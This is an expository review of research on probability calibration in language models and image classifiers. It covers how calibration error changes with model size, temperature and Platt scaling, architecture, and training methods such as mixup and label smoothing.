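| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Pythia and Llama 2 | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
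| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Across all four families, the exponent is about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. A model 100 times larger would have about 80% as much calibration error on prose and 25% as much on code. With an exponent of −0.10, reducing calibration error tenfold would require a ten-billion-fold increase in scale.

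The predictions match the measurements fairly well, but they cover only three kinds of text, and Cao and colleagues say that confirming the relationship would take more. The formula also needs α to be above 1, since otherwise the probabilities of infinitely many tokens can't add up to 1, so the prediction for Wikipedia is only an extrapolation. The Pythia models all trained on the same data, so the argument, taken literally, implies no improvement with size on any text, and the improvement on code must have some other cause. The newer families may do better because their developers ended pre-training with cleaner and less varied data, but most of those details are not public.

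The simple model's miscalibration comes from a limited sample rather than the network's size, because q falls to zero as the data grows without limit. But the missing correction for whole texts is a failure of closure at any size. The experiments don't show how much each contributes.

### Lowering entropy without raising the loss

Developers often reduce the randomness of generated text by sampling at a lower temperature or excluding unlikely tokens. Cao and colleagues found that temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 lowered entropy but raised log loss, as one would expect if the models' token temperature was already close to the optimum. The temperature that made entropy equal to log loss was similar for models of different sizes.

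Instruction tuning usually had the same two effects, and it left some of the largest models with too little entropy. Llama 3 was an exception. Its calibration error grew after tuning, but the researchers suspect a problem with its tokenizer settings.

A better correction would account for what each token leads to. Expanding the whole-text temperature to first order gives

new probability of a token ∝ exp[(1 + α) ln p(token) − α · F],

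where α is now the strength of the correction and F is the entropy of the rest of the text if the model chooses that token. The correction penalises tokens that lead to uncertain continuations. As with semantic confidence, the model would have to predict its own future output, though here it needs only the amount of uncertainty and not the answer.

Theorem 5.2 of the paper shows that this can work in principle. If one can train predictors of F with an average error of at most δ, the procedure brings the entropy calibration error to at most about 2δ per token, plus a term for imperfect optimisation, without raising the log loss. It needs a separate predictor for each position and candidate token, which means over 50 million predictors for 1,024 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000. Cao and colleagues call the procedure impractical.

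### Confidence that a model states in words

One can also ask a model to state how confident it is. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tests this on eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The table shows the results for the Qwen2.5 models.

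| Parameters | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.337 | 0.497 | 0.224 | 0.631 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.665 | 0.210 | 0.429 | 0.412 |
| 3 billion | 0.750 | 0.229 | 0.590 | 0.389 |
| 7 billion | 0.879 | 0.043 | 0.692 | 0.211 |
| 14 billion | 0.918 | 0.023 | 0.785 | 0.129 |

Calibration error falls with model size, with one small exception, because accuracy rises towards a nearly constant stated confidence. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and dataset, and the larger models did not state lower confidence. If a model always states a confidence of 0.9, its ECE is 0.57 at an accuracy of one third and 0.02 at an accuracy of 92%.

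This trend is not evidence about log-loss optima, because the stated number is part of the text the model generates. Log loss on that text rewards predicting which number a writer would put there, not how often the answer is right, and instruction tuning often adds other objectives. If the stated confidence were a forecast minimising log loss with a free scale and constant, no affine map of its logit could improve it. But Platt scaling, which is such a map, lowered the ECE of the smallest Gemma 3 model on ARC from 0.687 to 0.030.

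Temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) only to 0.262. Shen proves that if every stated confidence is above 1/2 and accuracy is below 1/2, no temperature can bring the ECE below 1/2 minus the accuracy. Dividing a positive logit by a positive temperature leaves it positive, so the confidence stays above 1/2. For the smallest Qwen model on TruthfulQA, this lower bound is 0.276, and the best temperature gave an ECE of 0.283. Platt scaling removes the bound because it also adds a constant to the logit, which can move the confidence below 1/2.

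The corrected forecasts of the smallest models are still not very useful. For models with fewer than two billion parameters, an incorrect answer was about as likely as a correct one to have the higher stated confidence, so recalibration can do little more than replace each stated confidence with the model's overall accuracy.

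## Image classifiers: size, training data and architecture

In the best-known measurements, the neural networks of the early 2000s were well calibrated and the much larger ones of the 2010s were overconfident. This is the opposite of what one would expect if limited capacity caused much of the miscalibration in image classifiers. But the larger networks had overfitted, so they were not at the log-loss optimum that the theory describes.

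### From 2005 to 2017

*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared the probabilities predicted by different learning methods. Naive Bayes, which treats all features as independent, pushed its predictions towards 0 and 1, while boosted trees pushed theirs away from 0 and 1. Neural networks had neither bias and were well calibrated. A talk of the same title (Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2005) described tests of 2,000 models on each of seven problems. Neural networks and bagged decision trees gave the best-calibrated predictions in those tests.

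In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that newer neural networks were no longer well calibrated. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence in its top label closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

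Both are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. To study size, Guo and colleagues trained one series of ResNets with 64 filters per layer and varied the depth, and another with 14 layers and varied the number of filters. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated, and the ECE grew substantially with both depth and width. Guo and colleagues found that greater capacity and weaker regularisation (measures against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights) are closely related to miscalibration, though they say they cannot claim causality.

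### Training past the lowest test loss

The training curves explain much of this miscalibration. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Its test loss fell sharply at epoch 250, when they lowered the learning rate, and then began to rise. As the loss rose, test error fell from 29% to 27%. They conclude that training was improving the network's classifications while making its probabilities less accurate.

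A simplified example shows how log loss and error can move in opposite directions. Suppose a network is right on 71% of test images and always gives its top label a probability of 0.80. After more training it is right on 73% but always gives 0.95. Scored only on whether the top label is right, its log loss rises from 0.63 to 0.85 nats, and its overconfidence grows from 0.09 to 0.22. (The error rates are those of the ResNet, but the confidences are invented.)

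A large network that has memorised almost all its training labels can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident. A small network still misclassifies many training images, and each confident mistake adds heavily to the loss, so minimising training loss limits its confidence.

Two other results from the same paper suggest overfitting. Temperature scaling corrected most of the miscalibration on most datasets, which it could not do if the output layer were at its population optimum. Strengthening the penalty on large weights kept improving the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet well after accuracy had begun to fall. Such a penalty can reduce overfitting without adding capacity.

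Guo and colleagues tested networks that had been trained past the point of lowest test loss. The theorems on recalibration concern networks at or near their lowest expected loss, so the trend with size doesn't contradict them.

### Large pretrained classifiers

By 2021, the trend no longer held for all image classifiers. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured 180 models from 16 families, and concentrated on the following:

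| Family | Design and training | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Early convolutional network | 62 |
| BiT | ResNets pretrained on large labelled datasets | 26 to 937 |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Convolutional, pretrained on hashtags | 88 to 829 |
| SimCLR | ResNets pretrained without labels | 26 to 384 |
| EfficientNet-NS | Convolutional, trained with label smoothing | 8 to 67 |
| CLIP | Trained to match images with text | 26 and 88 |
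| ViT | Vision Transformers pretrained on large labelled datasets | 87 to 633 |
| MLP-Mixer | Neither convolution nor attention, pretrained on large labelled datasets | 60 to 590 |

All the models except CLIP were trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. CLIP chose among the class names without being trained on ImageNet's labels. Minderer and colleagues used 10,000 held-out images to fit a temperature and 40,000 to measure the ECE of the top label, in 100 bins of equal size.

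ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the networks that Guo and colleagues tested. CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy. AlexNet dates from 2012, so an older, simpler network isn't necessarily well calibrated.

Temperature scaling made the differences between model families clearer. ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT had overlapped before scaling because some models were too confident or not confident enough on average. After scaling, ViT and MLP-Mixer had a lower ECE than BiT at a given accuracy. BiT's calibration also became similar to that of the ImageNet ResNets from the 2017 paper, which suggests that the ResNets had differed from BiT mainly in average confidence.

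### Size within a family

Within most families, larger models had a slightly higher ECE after temperature scaling but a clearly lower error rate. The exception was ResNeXt-WSL, whose larger models had both lower ECE and lower error. Two ImageNet comparisons from the part of the paper on the cost of decisions show how small the changes in calibration were.

| Model | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
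| Smaller ViT | 0.194 | 0.010 |
| Larger ViT | 0.118 | 0.017 |
| BiT with shorter pretraining | 0.232 | 0.019 |
| BiT with longer pretraining | 0.176 | 0.028 |

Sampling noise accounts for part of these values. With 400 images per bin, a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidence was always near 0.8 would have a measured ECE of about 0.016. This ECE would be lower if the classifier's confidence varied, but the smaller ViT could still be close to perfectly calibrated.

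Noise can reverse the apparent trend with size. Less accurate models have noisier bins, and using more bins increases the noise, so smaller models begin to look worse calibrated than larger ones. Minderer and colleagues found that ECE was nearly linear in error rate among temperature-scaled BiT models, but the number of bins determined whether the slope was positive or negative.

The larger models' higher ECE would rarely justify choosing a smaller one. Minderer and colleagues considered a user who can ignore a prediction at a fixed cost, for example by referring a medical image to a doctor. The larger ViT had a lower total cost than the smaller one at every combination of costs and referral rates they tested. Like the overconfident weather forecaster, it was less well calibrated but more informative.

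The trend with size also reversed for most families when the test images were blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted. All models were worse calibrated on these images, but calibration worsened more slowly in larger models. This is useful in practice, but we can infer little from it about miscalibration on the training distribution.

ECE after temperature scaling is the most relevant measure for the capacity account, because a capacity limit leaves an error that no temperature can remove. After scaling, the smallest BiT model, with 26 million parameters, had an ECE of only about 0.018, part of which was noise, so a capacity limit could have caused little miscalibration. The higher ECE of larger models isn't evidence against such a limit, because a larger family can have a worse-calibrated optimum, as in the overlapping uniforms example.

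### Convolution and attention

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position, so each output depends only on a small neighbourhood of the image. The network usually combines information from opposite corners only after several layers. This design builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears.

A Vision Transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a vector. A 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR image cut into 4-by-4-pixel patches gives 64 vectors. Each attention layer updates every vector with a weighted average of information from all the patches, using weights computed from the patches. Opposite corners can therefore interact in the first layer. MLP-Mixer also works on patches, but it combines them with learned weights that are the same for every image.

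Parameter counts are only a rough guide to capacity when comparing such designs. Two of the ViT models differ mainly in patch width, which is 16 pixels in one and 32 in the other. The model with smaller patches has slightly fewer parameters but does more computation per image and is more powerful.

Minderer and colleagues suggest that the assumptions built into convolution may explain why BiT was worse calibrated than ViT. The recalibration theory gives no direct reason to expect this, because both designs normally end with a free output layer and have many earlier layers that could compute a correction. If architecture matters, it probably affects calibration by changing the features the network learns or the way it overfits.

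### Transformers on small datasets

Transformers are not always well calibrated. In *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, Jordahn and Olmos (2024) trained a Vision Transformer with about 9.5 million parameters from scratch on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 82.6% and its ECE was 0.137, compared with 92.5% and 0.059 for a wide ResNet on the same data.

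They then froze the layers that extract features, replaced the final layers with three new ones, and trained the new layers with log loss on the same training images. The table shows the ECE at each stage. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Network and data | As first trained | After temperature scaling | After retraining the final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.059 | 0.044 | 0.022 |
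| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.217 | 0.152 | 0.071 |
| Wide ResNet, SVHN | 0.035 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.137 | not tested | 0.018 |

The transformer's features were therefore good enough for much better-calibrated forecasts with almost no change in accuracy, so a shortage of capacity in its attention layers can't explain the original ECE of 0.137.

The new final layers might have improved calibration by adding the missing capacity. Jordahn and Olmos checked this with the wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 by training a network that had the new layers from the start. Its ECE was 0.067, compared with 0.022 when they trained the same layers separately on frozen features. Both networks belonged to the same model family, so only the training could have made the difference. They ran the original networks only once each, and the retraining results are the best of six sizes for the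 new layers, so the exact figures may somewhat overstate the improvement.

Jordahn and Olmos stopped training all their networks at the lowest validation loss, but this didn't leave the wide ResNet calibrated, just as it didn't for the ResNet-18 of Berta and colleagues. Temperature scaling lowered the wide ResNet's loss on CIFAR-10 from 0.494 to 0.297 nats on the test images and from 0.104 to 0.063 on the training images, so the output layer wasn't at its log-loss optimum even on the training data.

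Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement*, compared compact transformers, which are designed for small datasets, with convolutional networks of similar accuracy. The transformers were worse calibrated than the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 but better calibrated on CIFAR-100.

| Data | Convolutional network | Accuracy | ECE | Compact transformer | Accuracy | ECE |
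|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.957 | 0.027 | CCT-6 | 0.953 | 0.079 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.937 | 0.048 | CVT-6 | 0.926 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 0.772 | 0.127 | CCT-6 | 0.773 | 0.057 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 0.725 | 0.163 | CVT-7 | 0.730 | 0.042 |

The transformers were underconfident in most bins, which might explain the reversal. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, so networks should overfit more on CIFAR-100. Overfitting worsens the calibration of an overconfident network, but it can improve that of an underconfident one.

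This comparison doesn't separate the effects of architecture and training, because Singh and colleagues matched the networks on accuracy but not on training. CCT also passes the image through convolutions before its attention layers, so it is a hybrid of the two designs.

### Thousands of small networks trained alike

*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) measured calibration in a much larger sample of 117,702 networks from NATS-Bench, a collection built for research on automated architecture design. The collection contains 39,234 convolutional designs, each trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet with 120 classes and images of 16 by 16 pixels.

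Most of these designs differ only in width. Each of five layers has between 8 and 64 filters, in steps of 8, which gives 32,768 combinations. All of them trained for 90 epochs. Comparing them is closer to a controlled test of size than comparing ResNets with Vision Transformers.

As the networks grew, the ECE on CIFAR-10 rose over the smallest sizes and then fell, while on the reduced ImageNet it kept rising. When every layer had the same width, going from 8 to 64 filters raised the ECE on the reduced ImageNet from about 0.03 to 0.08 but changed it only modestly on CIFAR-10.

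The rise and fall on CIFAR-10 resembles the pattern across the three families in the overlapping-uniforms example, but overfitting can produce the same shape. As networks grow, they first become more confident on new images than their accuracy justifies. Once they are nearly certain about everything, their ECE is close to their error rate, which falls as they become more accurate. When Tao and colleagues searched the collection for the most accurate designs on CIFAR-10, they found networks with an error rate of about 0.06 and an ECE of about 0.042, which is about 70% of the maximum that overconfidence could produce at that error rate.

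On the reduced ImageNet, the narrowest networks may have been nearly calibrated. The test set has only about 3,000 images, so with 15 bins even a perfectly calibrated network could have a measured ECE of roughly 0.025. The wider networks were miscalibrated, but lack of capacity is an unlikely cause because they had more capacity than the narrow ones.

The other designs in NATS-Bench differ in how their layers connect. Their ranking by ECE on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with their ranking on CIFAR-100, even though the two datasets contain similar photographs, and no correlation with their ranking on the reduced ImageNet. Tao and colleagues also found little correlation between ImageNet and either CIFAR dataset among 11 vision transformers. An architecture that is well calibrated on one dataset is therefore not necessarily well calibrated on another.

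Temperature scaling also changed the rankings. On CIFAR-10, a network's ECE before scaling barely predicted its ECE afterwards. Comparing architectures without temperature scaling may therefore mostly measure how overconfident their training left them.

### Data, training methods and architecture

The amount of training data has a large effect on calibration when it changes how much a network overfits. Singh and colleagues' ResNet-50 results allow an unusually clean comparison because the same architecture had almost the same test accuracy on two datasets of very different sizes.

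| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | about 1.3 million |
| Training accuracy | 0.994 | 0.779 |
| Test accuracy | 0.772 | 0.758 |
| ECE | 0.127 | 0.034 |
| Temperature used | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The network was almost four times better calibrated on ImageNet, where it had not memorised the training set, than on CIFAR-100. The number of images was not the only difference, because the network trained for 100 epochs on ImageNet and 300 on CIFAR-100.

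More pretraining data had no such effect. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smallest model had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively, and a larger model had 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236. But every model was fine-tuned on the same ImageNet images after pretraining, so extra pretraining data would not necessarily prevent overfitting during fine-tuning.

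The training method can also change the ECE a good deal at the same network size. The figures in the table below are from Singh and colleagues. Mixup means training on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. DenseNet-121 is another convolutional network, and STL-10 is a small set of photographs in ten classes.

| Network and data | Log loss alone | With label smoothing | With mixup |
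|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.036 |
| VGG-16, STL-10 | 0.096 | 0.064 | 0.037 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.034 | 0.059 | 0.018 |

Mixup more than halved the ECE of the DenseNet on CIFAR-100 but raised it on CIFAR-10. Label smoothing improved the calibration of VGG-16 on STL-10 but worsened that of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. One explanation is that both methods lower confidence, which helps a very overconfident network but can overcorrect one that was only slightly overconfident.

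Lowering confidence can also make it less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered the ECE from 0.048 to 0.039, but the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.91 to 0.76. Minderer and colleagues similarly found that label smoothing appeared to improve an EfficientNet's calibration before temperature scaling, but the version trained without label smoothing was the best calibrated after scaling.

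The main evidence that architecture affects calibration is that ViT and MLP-Mixer are better calibrated than BiT. The advantage remains after temperature scaling, so differences in average confidence don't fully explain it. Neither do model size and pretraining data, and none of the three families used label smoothing. But each family had its own training recipe, and training recipes can have larger effects. The advantage is about 0.01 in ECE, while mixup changed the ECE of a single network by as much as 0.06. Minderer and colleagues call the role of architecture a speculation that needs further work.

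A fairer test would train a Vision Transformer and a modern convolutional network on the same data with the same recipe. Tao and colleagues included two modern convolutional networks, called ConvNeXt, and five Vision Transformers, all pretrained on the same collection of captioned images. They reported correlations between calibration measures for these models but did not report how the two designs compared.

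### Evidence about capacity itself

None of these studies fully isolates the effect of capacity, because every network trained repeatedly on a limited set of images. When Guo and colleagues or Tao and colleagues made a network larger, they increased its ability both to represent corrections and to overfit.

The most informative result comes from a very small convolutional network that Jordahn and Olmos trained on CIFAR-10. Its layer sizes add up to 62,006 parameters. It had almost the same accuracy on training and test images, so it had hardly overfitted. Its accuracy was 72.5%, 20 percentage points below the wide ResNet's, but its ECE was 0.010. With 10,000 test images in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated network would typically have an ECE of about 0.008.

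This network was too small to classify images well, but its confidence was still a good estimate of how often its top label was right. This is consistent with the argument that correcting one number takes few extra units, and with LeNet's good calibration on CIFAR-100. A calibration error as large as the 0.118 that logistic regression had on the overlapping uniforms would have been easy to see.

This is still only one network. Top-label calibration is also a weak test, because errors on different classes can cancel and it ignores the probabilities of the other nine labels.

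A capacity limit is slightly more plausible for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Its accuracy was only about 0.021 higher on training images than on test images. If the calibration gap was smaller than this difference, as in the experiments of Carrell and colleagues, the network had an ECE of at least 0.013 on its training images, which overfitting can't explain. But the training accuracy may have been measured on randomly cropped or flipped images, which are harder to classify. The true difference in accuracy would then be larger, and overfitting could explain the whole ECE.

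One could measure the effect of capacity directly by training networks of different widths on a stream of new images, such as the synthetic CIFAR images that Carrell and colleagues used, until their loss stopped falling. Measuring each class separately after temperature scaling would then show how much of the remaining miscalibration comes from limited width.
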